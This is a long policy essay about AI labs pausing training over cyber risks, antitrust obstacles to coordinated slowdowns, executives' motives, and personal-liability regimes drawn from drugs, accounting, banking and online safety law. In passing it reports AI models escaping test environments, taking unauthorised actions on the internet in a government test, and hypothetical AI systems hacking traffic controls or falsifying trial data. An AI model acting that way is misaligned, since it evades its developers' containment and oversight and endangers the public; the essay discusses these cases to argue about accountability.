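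The restraint also applied only to the release. Anthropic had already built the model, and nine weeks later the public could use one like it. The delay gave some defenders a head start, which is valuable in computer security, but it did not slow AI development. Its largest effect may have been political. Axios credited the Mythos disclosure with pushing the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper.

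OpenAI's episode affected more of the lab's internal work, and OpenAI was less able to absorb the disruption. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that the company's August pause in work on its Astra model also delayed the model's wider release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, gave two reasons for caution: the Hugging Face incident, and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The framework is OpenAI's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

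OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while smaller runs continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. It also expanded its monitoring. According to 刘, the new system should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and OpenAI estimated that it uses about 20% as much computing power as whatever it monitors. On 23 October, the company said it had resumed training its most advanced models after tightening security and cutting off their internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

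OpenAI stopped some of its training even though it was behind and under pressure. 刘 reports that some of its investors were disappointed with the second quarter, in which revenue grew by 18% but the operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. However, Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect only later ones. 刘 also quotes sceptics who wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for a training run that was going badly. Outsiders could not tell a real safety pause from such an excuse, which is a good argument for embedded evaluators.

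The claim that no lab can slow down alone is not literally true. ABC News noted that the leading labs could in theory slow down at any time, and two of them have held something back for a few weeks. Both were responding to a specific fault or dangerous ability, and OpenAI's pause was meant mainly to make its own research safer, as Huang would advise. Neither lab slowed down to give society or the rest of the industry time to catch up. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would be valuable, but no frontier lab has tried a delay of that length alone. Semafor reported that he and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said this year that they could not slow down unilaterally. The evidence so far suggests that they could, but would not risk doing so for long.

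### The antitrust dispute

Executives who agree with competitors to slow down may break competition law, though any of them can legally slow down alone. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat agreements to limit output especially harshly. An agreement between labs to delay or slow the training of their next models looks much like an agreement to limit output. Safety is a weak defence, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

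Felstead (2026) raised the problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic had suggested a coordinated and verified pause. In September Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) described this as a request for possible waivers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the companies were trying to protect themselves from competitors.

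Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies asking for both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His suspicion has some logic. If Congress ordered every lab to slow down, the labs would not need an exemption, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. A lab that sincerely wants regulation needs an exemption only until the law passes, or for matters the law leaves to the companies. But Congress has been slow, so it is reasonable to want a temporary exemption.

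Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow AI down. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. They quoted Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would require a waiver, and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. Altman was talking about his own company's safety work, although together the two statements can look like an admission that coordination needs a waiver and a decision to go ahead without one. The plaintiffs have to show an actual agreement, and executives who each praise the same essay have not obviously made one. Even a weak lawsuit may have an effect, because if lawyers tell executives to say less about slowing down, each lab will find it harder to learn whether the others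 would follow its example.

Some competition specialists doubt that the labs need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors about this in November, and one of the answers it offered them was that no exemption is needed because existing antitrust principles can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection and oversight. For instance, a company can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed collaboration. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose their own structure for safety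 talks.

An American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about the possible collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Europe's antitrust chief, as the headline indicates, sees competition as a protection against AI risk, while Amodei sees it as one of the causes. Both can be partly right, because competition may push labs to make their agents more reliable for paying customers while leaving them less time to study dangers that customers never see.

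The labs could probably defend in court a plan to share test methods or report incidents to one another, since it would make their products safer without limiting what anyone sells. An agreement on how fast each may advance would be much harder to defend. This is a problem for Amodei, because a dangerous race would call for an agreement on speed, and the cooperation that is easiest to defend mainly reduces accidents. It suits Huang, since the law leaves an executive free to do what he recommends. The labs could lawfully slow down together only under a waiver or a statute, and both require the government to act.

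### Disbelief, profit and regulatory capture

Executives say they keep building because of competitive pressure. Critics offer less flattering explanations, the simplest being that the executives do not believe their own warnings. Quartz read an earlier essay by Amodei about AI risk as partly a "positioning statement", and a warning that a product may be powerful enough to threaten humanity also suggests that the product is worth buying.

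Several facts suggest that disbelief is not the whole explanation. Amodei had been working on AI risk since 2016, long before Anthropic existed. The worry is also common among people who do not run labs. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10% chance when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Joe Benton quit his job on a safety team at Anthropic over the same concern. He wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. The surveyed researchers and Benton could be wrong about the danger, but their views do not look like marketing.

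Someone can also sincerely believe in a 10% risk and keep building. An executive who thinks rivals would build the same systems anyway will compare the risk if their company takes part with the risk if it doesn't, and taking part may seem to add little risk or even reduce it. The weakness of this reasoning is that it recommends the course that also brings the executive money, influence and interesting work, so they have an incentive to check it less carefully than an argument for stopping.

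Profit is therefore a strong explanation for why these executives keep building. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. The company was preparing to go public, had made a profit in two consecutive quarters, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and concluded that the industry should not police itself. Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" in the essay that Quartz discussed.

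Profit explains the warnings less well. A company about to sell shares does not usually benefit from telling the public that its industry could cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic's warnings have brought it into conflict with the administration. The leading company might still profit from a slowdown that kept it ahead. But Altman also supported pacing AI development while OpenAI was behind Anthropic in revenue. ABC News reported that OpenAI was holding off on a public offering this year while it continued its safety efforts, though Altman may have had other reasons to wait, such as the disappointing second quarter.

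The charge of regulatory capture concerns what the executives ask for. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks said in August that an AI agency would amount to "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences, and that models would wait in long queues for approval. Forkast argued that Amodei's and Altman's approaches would both protect established companies, Amodei's through the cost of complying with regulation and Altman's through the credibility and testing facilities that a company needs to join an industry-led scheme. It considered Altman's version cheaper but harder for outsiders to inspect.

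Regulatory capture is a real danger, and it is easier to check for than sincerity. Readers can look at whom a proposed rule covers, whether its costs fall on small companies, and who would write the tests. Whatever executives' motives for requesting it, a rule that applied only to the few companies training the most expensive models would give them little protection from small rivals, while a licence required of everyone would give them a good deal. Capture also doesn't explain why OpenAI interrupted its own training in August, since that put no burden on anyone else.

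These explanations are compatible with one another and with the executives' own. Amodei can believe that the danger is real, want Anthropic to win, and prefer rules that Anthropic would find easy to follow. Whether executives give something up to act on their warnings, when they can, is a better test than looking for a single true motive, which is unlikely to settle anything. Both labs have done this to some extent, but only for short periods, and Anthropic has also revised the promises in its safety framework.

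### Hypocrisy and the truth of the warning

Many people who are angry at the executives accuse them of hypocrisy. Philosophers who have studied this accusation separate the question of whether a person has the standing to blame others from the question of whether what the person says is true, but people in this debate often treat the two as one.

G. A. Cohen, in *Casting the First Stone* (2006), described two ways to silence a critic without denying the criticism. One can reply that the critic has done something just as bad, or that the critic shares responsibility for the thing being criticized. Both replies apply to a lab's chief executive who condemns the AI race. Anthropic trains frontier models as its rivals do, and by leading, it also speeds them up, as Amodei admits. Cohen argued that such replies can take away a critic's right to condemn the conduct, but do not show that the conduct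 is acceptable.

R. Jay Wallace argued in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010) that people who blame others commit themselves to examining their own conduct by the same standard. Hypocritical blame is wrong because hypocrites skip that examination and so claim a protection from blame that they deny to everyone else. On this account, a critic can recover some standing to blame others by admitting fault and changing course. Amodei has done part of this by writing that similar though less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own. He has also admitted to making many mistakes. If he denounced OpenAI for racing while excusing Anthropic, he would lose that standing.

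A speaker's moral standing matters less when they warn than when they blame. Listeners may resent a smoker who lectures them about their own cigarettes, but the smoker's habit has no bearing on whether smoking causes cancer. Similarly, Amodei's decision to keep building AI does not make a dangerous swarm of agents any less likely.

His conduct can still count as evidence, as Scott Aikin argued in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (2008). *Tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", means answering a claim by pointing to the speaker's own behaviour. Textbooks class it as a fallacy, but Aikin identified cases in which it bears indirectly on the issue. Inconsistent behaviour may suggest that speakers are insincere or do not know what they are talking about, which matters when listeners have to rely on their word. Sacks's dare to the labs to slow down first is an argument of this kind.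 It has some force against forecasts that rest on an executive's private judgment, such as Amodei's timetable for a swarm taking over the internet, but much less where outsiders have seen the problem for themselves. According to 刘, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine test.

Inconsistency may also suggest that the speaker's advice is impractical. If even the people most frightened of AI do not slow down, perhaps nobody can do so alone. Aikin noted that the accused can sometimes use the charge of inconsistency to support their own case, which he called "tu quoque judo". An executive can say that being unable to act on a sincere belief shows how strong the pressure is, and so why everyone needs a common rule. On this argument, Amodei's behaviour is evidence for the letter's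 claim about competition and against Huang's denial of it.

Executives can legitimately cite competition as a reason to keep building, but it excuses them only for failing to do what competition actually prevents. It may excuse a lab that keeps improving its models because its rivals will not stop, but not one that runs a dangerous test in a badly isolated environment. OpenAI showed with its pause in August that a lab can stop and repair its test environments without waiting for anyone else.

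## The case for holding AI executives liable in person

Competition is also a poor excuse for an executive who ignores warnings from the lab's own safety staff. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Giorgos Tsetis (2026) argued that responsibility has to be both personal and legal, so the law should be able to punish such an executive as well as the company.

Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair growth supplements, and led it for almost a decade. He writes that he was legally responsible for any harm the supplements caused, and he thinks it was good that this worry kept him awake at night. He says AI executives have no such worry. They can make billions from a decision that endangers the public, and if it goes wrong, their company pays a penalty that is small relative to its value, "just another line item". He contrasts this with accounting, where an executive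 who misstates revenue to investors can be personally liable.

Tsetis has invested in the industry he wants to make liable, including in Anthropic, xAI, the computing company Positron AI, and Lila, which uses AI for scientific discovery. Investors in AI have some reason to play down its dangers, which makes his concern more credible. But shareholders bear the cost of a fine on Anthropic and not of a fine on its chief executive, so personal liability is an easy penalty for investors to support. Tsetis wants both companies and their executives to face consequences, and he expects personal liability to build the consumer trust that AI companies need.

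He welcomed the September White House accord, in which the labs committed to internal risk controls, independent audits and board-level oversight of safety. But the accord and the labs' safety frameworks are voluntary, and he concluded that "when it comes to AI, voluntary isn't enough".

### New law or old law

Tsetis's proposal would require new legislation, because a legislature would have to create the liability. He calls it "another layer of accountability", on top of the state laws and federal bills already under way. His own worries about liability also came largely from regulation. American supplement makers are subject to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which sets rules for their products and allows prosecutors to charge managers when the company breaks them.

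The economist Dean Baker comes closer to treating personal liability as an alternative to regulation. In Resilience's *If the AI executives are driving drunk, we should nail them* (2026), he calls criminal liability the "simplest route". He would welcome sensible regulation but doubts that the present administration would provide it, so he looks to existing law and state prosecutors. His hypothetical cases include an AI system that hacks into a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes, and one that falsifies clinical trial data. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) asks whether executives would take more care if they faced prosecution whenever their autonomous systems committed a cyberattack.

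Existing criminal law is a weaker basis for holding AI executives personally liable than Baker suggests. Most serious crimes require proof of a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness, and an executive whose AI agent broke into a computer against everyone's wishes may have had neither. The drunk driving in Baker's title is a crime even if the driver gets home safely, but only because legislatures wrote a specific offence and gave the police a breath test for alcohol, which has no equivalent for AI models.

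These proposals would treat the Hugging Face incident differently. If executives faced charges whenever their system committed a cyberattack, OpenAI's leaders would have faced them in July. Tsetis says he would punish only leaders who release systems they know to be seriously risky, who underfund their safety teams or ignore those teams' warnings, or who hide problems. OpenAI had not released the stronger of the two models, and it disclosed its part within days. A case against its executives would probably depend on whether they knew, when the test went ahead, that the model had escaped from other test environments.

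Tsetis does not say whether the liability should be civil or criminal. The choice matters because a company can often insure its executives against damages or reimburse them, but an executive sentenced to prison has to serve the sentence personally.

### Food and drugs: the responsible corporate officer

The strictest American version of personal liability applies to people who run food, drug and medical device companies. It rests on a 1943 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, the president of a company that repackaged medicines and mislabelled them. Prosecutors had not shown that he meant to break the law or took any part in the mislabelling. The Court accepted that the statute could apply to a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger", because the alternative was to make the public bear the risk.

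In 1975 the Court confirmed the rule in the case of John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a national food chain. Law Journal Newsletters (2016) reported that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told Park about poor conditions in the company's warehouses, where rodents were contaminating the food, and he had not fixed them. Under cross-examination he admitted that sanitary storage was something he was "responsible for in the entire operation", according to WilmerHale's *The Crime of Doing Nothing* (2007). The trial court fined him $250, $50 on each of five counts.

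Under the Park doctrine, a prosecutor has to prove that the company broke the Act and that the executive had the authority to prevent or correct the violation but did not. Ignorance is no defence, though an executive can escape conviction if preventing the violation was impossible. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, or three years if the executive intended to defraud or mislead. The doctrine also applies under the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act (Mondaq, 2012). It always requires a violation by the company, so an AI version would need a statute for the lab to violate.

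Prosecutors used the responsible corporate officer doctrine extensively in the 1960s and 1970s, according to FDA Law Blog's *Will We See More Strict Liability Prosecutions?* (2009), but they have used it little since. In *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers*, Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim (2022) searched legal databases and government press releases for drug and device cases since 2000 and found 13 prosecutions of executives at six companies. Eleven executives pleaded guilty and juries convicted the other two. Jail terms ranged from zero to nine months, and fines and forfeitures from zero to $19 million.

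In ten of the 13 cases, prosecutors alleged that the executive was complicit or personally involved, which the doctrine does not require. The exceptions were three executives of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, who pleaded guilty in 2007. Ropes & Gray's *DOJ intensifies pressure against corporate executives in off label marketing arena* (2007) noted that the FDA had long limited the doctrine to executives who had received a warning or otherwise knew of the violation. Skadden (2018) reviewed ten years of prosecutions and found that the government still mainly pursued officers who allegedly knew of the violation. So although the doctrine looks like liability without fault, it has worked in practice much like the knowledge test that Tsetis proposes.

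Food executives have occasionally gone to prison as well. In the DeCoster case, which followed a salmonella outbreak from contaminated eggs, an appeals court upheld prison sentences for a father and son. The sentences surprised many in the industry, according to Faegre Baker Daniels' *A Little Knowledge Goes a Long Way* (2017).

Nobody has measured the doctrine's deterrent effect directly. Daval and colleagues inferred from the frequency and severity of known misconduct that the threat of prosecution deters drug and device companies too little, if at all. Their inference is reasonable, though known misconduct doesn't include the violations that fear prevented. Prosecutors also seldom carry out the threat. Only one of the 16 largest drug company settlements between 2000 and 2015, Purdue's, led to Park charges against individuals. We can therefore learn little from this evidence about what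 regular prosecution would do.

### Company accounts: the signed certificate

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign a certificate with each quarterly and annual report. They must certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood, and that they have evaluated the internal controls meant to bring problems to their attention.

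A prosecutor has to prove that the signer knew the report fell short of the law's requirements. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $1 million fine for knowingly signing a false certificate, and twenty years and $5 million for doing so wilfully.

The certificate makes it harder, but not impossible, for an executive to claim that nobody told them. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. He blamed his subordinates, and a jury acquitted him in 2005, even though several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Prosecutors have rarely relied on false certification alone since then, because ordinary fraud charges usually cover the same conduct. The effect of the signature is also hard to isolate, since the same Act changed how auditors work and set up a body to inspect them.

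In a similar certificate, an AI executive could state that the lab had run the tests in its safety framework and reported the results accurately. A court could judge much more easily whether that statement was true than whether the model was safe.

### British banks: a named manager for every risk

A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped accountability around the financial crisis by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The United Kingdom responded in 2016 with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

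The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes a system in which each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities and each firm keeps a map of who is in charge of what. The regulators approve candidates for the senior posts. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under control and within the rules.

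If something fails, the regulator can look up which manager was responsible for that area, but must then show that the manager did not take reasonable steps. Financial Reporter's *'Reckless' senior bankers face jail under new law* reported that the government had dropped its plan to make managers prove they had acted properly. Regulators can fine managers or ban them from the industry. Reckless management of a bank is also a criminal offence, but one lawyer quoted in New Law Journal said it was very unlikely ever to lead to a successful prosecution.

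The regulators have completed few cases:

- In the first, they fined the chief executive of Barclays, James Staley, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter to the bank (Brearley, in *Barclays boss fined more than £640,000 in whistleblowing case*).

- Between 2016 and 2020 the FCA finished 18 investigations into senior managers under the regime. One led to a fine, one to a ban and one to a written undertaking, and 15 led to no formal enforcement action.

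- In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former information chief of TSB, £81,620 after a botched computer migration disrupted customers' banking. It had fined the bank £18.9 million over the same incident, according to Taylor Wessing's *Ex CIO fined for bank IT migration failures* (2023).

- It later fined Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, about £118,800. Bank of England listed among his failings that he had not properly checked statements he made to the regulator. *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps* counted this as only the third successful action against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules since 2016.

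Enforcement has increased somewhat. Ashurst found that the FCA opened seven cases against senior managers between November 2024 and July 2025, three of them against chief executives. But Linklaters' *How likely is it that any given SMF holder is under FCA* put the share of senior posts under open investigation at about 0.02%.

The regime nonetheless seems to have changed behaviour. In a Prudential Regulation Authority survey, 94% of senior managers said it had brought meaningful improvements, although the regulator advised caution because it was surveying firms it supervises. The Banking Standards Board, an independent body, asked bank staff whether their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence, but the range of staff surveyed also widened over that period, and there was no comparison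 group of banks outside the regime.

Interviews gave similar results. For *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed senior people in the industry, some of whom described more conscientious decisions and clearer records of how managers had reached them. Other measures showed less evidence of change. The Prudential Regulation Authority could not confirm that the regime had increased cuts to executives' bonuses, and in about four and a half years firms had reported only 16 breaches of the conduct rules by senior managers, who held about 7,850 posts in total.

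If the improvement is real, it came with very few punishments. Rare prosecutions seem to have done little to deter American drug executives, and daily supervision may explain the difference. After important meetings, British supervisors increasingly write to a bank to ask which senior manager will deal with a particular risk. These requests can put pressure on managers who are never investigated, but they require a regulator in regular contact with the firm, and the AI labs have no such regulator.

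The government now wants to lighten the regime. A bill before Parliament in July 2026 would remove much of the regime's detail from statute and let firms notify regulators of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

### Online platforms: the duty to answer the regulator

The United Kingdom's *Online Safety Act 2023* takes a narrower approach. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can send a company a notice demanding information about its service, and may require the company to name a senior manager in its reply. If the company commits an offence by failing to comply, the named manager also commits an offence unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent the failure.

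Other information offences listed by Kangs Solicitors are giving Ofcom false information, destroying documents it has asked for, and supplying documents encrypted so that it cannot read them. Penalties range from a fine to two years in prison for the most serious offences. RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* stresses that the Act does not make directors criminally liable for everything their companies do. Officers can also be liable for certain company offences that they consented to or that resulted from their neglect.

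Early enforcement targeted companies. Kingsley Napley (2026) reported that Ofcom fined a file-sharing service £20,000 in December 2025 for failing to comply with an information notice. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged any manager with failing to prevent such a breach, so there are no cases from which to measure the offence's effect.

The approach would suit AI labs in one respect, because the evidence about a model's behaviour is mostly inside the lab, and a manager who risks prosecution for withholding it has a reason to hand it over. A prosecutor wouldn't need to show that the model had hurt anyone, or even that it was dangerous.

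### An invented example: $200 million for shipping early

A hypothetical example shows the problem with punishing executives only after harm occurs. Suppose an executive will gain $200 million, mostly in shares, by releasing a model before its safety tests are complete. The early release has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. If it does, the chance of conviction is only 10%, because causes are hard to trace and the executive can afford good lawyers. The executive therefore faces a 0.1% chance of being convicted for releasing the model early.

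The chance of conviction is therefore 10% of 1%, or one in a thousand. For an executive who simply weighs gains against losses, the penalty would have to be worth $200 billion to cancel the gain, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $200 billion is an expected loss of $200 million. Hardly anyone has that much to lose. An executive who doesn't is judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay for the harm they might cause, so the threat of having to pay doesn't fully deter them.

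Making conviction easier does not solve the problem. Even if the law dropped the need to prove intent, as the Park doctrine does, and courts convicted every time harm occurred, the penalty would still have to be equivalent to $20 billion to deter executives, because the risk they take leads to harm only one time in 100.

Now suppose the executive must certify before release that the tests are complete, and that inspectors and courts catch half of all false certificates. The necessary penalty falls to $400 million. A court could take away the $200 million gain and add a prison term or a lifetime ban that the executive would dread as much as losing another $200 million.

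| What the law punishes | Chance of punishment | Penalty needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, with 10% of cases ending in conviction | 0.1% | $200 billion |
| Harm, with every case ending in conviction | 1% | $20 billion |
| A false certificate, with half of them caught | 50% | $400 million |

Many executives would hold back a model because they did not want to hurt people, and many fear prison or disgrace more than these sums imply. But any penalty that applies only after harm is weakened by the low probability of harm on each occasion. This helps explain why Sarbanes-Oxley punishes executives for certifying false financial reports whether or not investors lose money, and why British bank managers are accountable for the steps they took. Penalties that don't depend on harm matter even more for the catastrophes that Dario Amodei and others fear, after which there might be no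 working court to hold a trial.

It also weakens Baker's case for relying on ordinary criminal law, which mostly applies after someone has been harmed. To punish skipped steps, someone must decide beforehand which steps are compulsory, and inspectors must check whether a lab has taken them, and both of these tasks are part of regulation.

An early version of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models, would have required a developer's chief technology officer or a more senior officer to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury. Amendments that August removed the criminal penalty, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. In October 2026, Tsetis wrote that Congress was considering safety requirements for frontier AI companies, but that nothing yet made their leaders personally accountable.

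### Scapegoats

Personal liability may fall on whoever is easiest to convict. In the United States, a company accused of a crime can often avoid trial through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which it pays a penalty and promises to reform. Only about a third of these agreements with public companies led to prosecutions of individuals, mostly middle and low-level employees, according to *Jobs and Punishment*. At an AI lab, the engineer who misconfigured a test environment would be a more obvious defendant than the chief executive who set the timetable.

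The British system reduces this danger by assigning responsibility to senior managers in advance. As chief executive of Wyelands, Hunter was responsible for the conduct of its whole business, whoever had done the work. But some of the danger remains. TSB's chief information officer was fined over the bank's migration, which was fair if he controlled it and less fair if others had set a schedule he could not change. A lab could also appoint a head of safety to carry the liability without giving that person the power to stop a release. A law could prevent this by placing the duty on whoever can actually order the release.

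Defence lawyers worry that personal liability would be unfair to executives. Wasserstein and Ellison (2022), in *No Walk in the Park*, replied to Daval and colleagues that punishing a company for its employees' actions is different from prosecuting individuals who were neither involved nor aware. WilmerHale's article describes the offence as being in the wrong position at the wrong time. This is a strong objection to imprisoning an executive who ran a careful company and was unlucky. It is a much weaker objection to punishing executives for a false certificate or a failure to take reasonable steps, because they have done something wrong.

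### Concealment and excessive caution

Tsetis says that personal liability makes leaders want to hear about problems early. That makes sense in his old industry, where ignorance is no defence. But his proposal applies when AI leaders "know" that their systems pose serious risks, so executives who could go to prison would have a reason to avoid finding out. A duty to take reasonable steps to find out would fit his argument better.

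Liability might also discourage disclosure. If OpenAI's executives had faced prosecution over the Hugging Face incident, their lawyers would probably have advised them to say less about it. Legislators could reduce this problem by treating prompt reports leniently and making concealment a separate offence, as the Online Safety Act does with falsifying or destroying information. Staley's fine for trying to identify an anonymous letter-writer also shows that personal liability can protect people who report problems.

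People in British finance most readily mention excessive caution as a drawback of personal liability. Some of Hickman and Brener's interviewees described managers who "lawyer up" and avoid risk to protect themselves. A survey of 60 senior managers by the trade body UK Finance found that banks had become more cautious, which the survey report presented as a success, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. Hickman and Brener found that fears of good candidates refusing senior posts mostly did not come true.

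Supporters of personal liability mainly want AI labs to be more cautious, but they should admit that the incentive is lopsided. An executive could go to prison if a medical model harmed patients, but would never answer for patients who died while a useful model was waiting for approval. A duty to take specified steps is safer in this respect than liability for every bad result, because an executive who has taken the steps can release the model without fear.

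### Decisions made by many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of identifying who is responsible when many officials contribute to a decision. The same problem could easily arise when an AI model escapes from a test environment. One team builds the environment, another turns off the model's guardrails, a third designs the test, and a manager approves the schedule. Each may act reasonably given what they know.

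The US Justice Department has had the same difficulty prosecuting corporate fraud. In a memo that Venable (2017) discussed, it said corporate decision-making is often "diffuse" and senior executives are often "insulated" from the daily work in which the offence occurs.

Thompson wanted to judge people by what each had contributed and whether they had a good excuse, such as ignorance that was not their own fault. He rejected both putting all the blame on the person at the top and spreading it across the whole organisation. He was writing about the moral responsibility of public officials, but the distinction carries over to the law. The Park doctrine is close to blaming the person at the top. The British duty of reasonable steps is closer to Thompson's approach, because liability depends on what managers did with the authority they had.

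Written statements of responsibility make it easier to identify who was responsible for a failure. Mishcon de Reya observed that in the TSB case the regulator apparently had no difficulty establishing that Abarca was the responsible manager. But Mondaq's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality* reports that FCA statistics cast doubt on whether the regime has broken through what the parliamentary commission called an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility".

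*The Mills Review*, a July 2026 FCA report on AI in retail finance, argued that in a technological arms race personal accountability could stop firms treating penalties as "a priced risk". But it also found that the British regime works well when people make decisions with AI's help and comes under pressure when AI acts by itself and people only monitor it. A manager is still named as responsible in those cases, but may find it hard to show that they had meaningful control.

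Oxford Law Blogs (2026) reported that AI is speeding up a shift from judging individuals to holding companies accountable. That shift seems right when an agent does something unexpected during a long task, since no executive chose the act. But people still decide to switch off guardrails, connect a test environment to the internet or cut the time allowed for checking. A law could require a lab to name, before a test begins, the executive who answers for each of those decisions.

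## The case for enforceable rules on AI companies

Naming an executive for each risky decision helps only if someone has also specified what that executive must do. Supporters of enforceable rules want the law to specify this and to place the duty on the company. Few of them object to "personal responsibility" in the moral sense, meaning an executive's own restraint, but they do not think it can replace rules.

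Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued for enforceable rules in two essays for the Brookings Institution. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published in September 2026, discussed the need to make labs take decisions in the public interest. Eight days after the White House accord, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) objected that the companies could still decide what their own oversight would cover and how far it would go. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

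### What a rule adds to a promise

A promise lasts only while the people in charge want to keep it. Freese (2026), in *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character*, points out that a responsible chief executive can leave, a cautious founder can have second thoughts, and investors can change their demands. Freese writes that food safety isn't built on a chief executive's feelings about salmonella. Even an executive acting in good faith will hold back less after coming to think the danger is smaller, and under Jensen Huang's rule, that executive should go faster.

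Governments change their minds too. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later. He could do this alone because it was an executive order, while repealing a statute takes a vote in both houses of Congress. Durability is therefore a reason to want legislation, but not much of a reason to want an executive order or a White House accord.

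Rules also bind companies that would never make voluntary commitments. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, but it still has to obey the Act. In November Dario Amodei gave this reason for wanting legislation, as quoted by VandeHei and Allen: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

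Universal compliance matters most if the danger comes from a race. A 2024 Brookings article warned that without enforceable, uniform standards some firms would cut corners and leave society to bear the consequences. In the invented race between two labs, breaking an agreement to slow down gained an executive 8 points and lost them 7, so a penalty worth more than 1 point would keep both labs to the agreement. If the rival kept racing, the penalty would have to exceed 2 points to make slowing down worthwhile, because slowing down alone loses the executive 3 points and removes only 1 point of risk. As with penalties on executives, a moderate fine that a lab expects to pay can deter more than a huge one that it doesn't.

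Several executives have asked for limits of this kind. *Asking Big Tech to police AI* (Pringle, 2024) reports that Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that regulating AI was essential, and proposed testing before release and some form of licensing. Elon Musk said the same year that "having a referee is a good thing". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said around the start of December 2026 that there was "no path forward without regulation". They may have other motives, but they know better than most people whether labs trust one another's promises.

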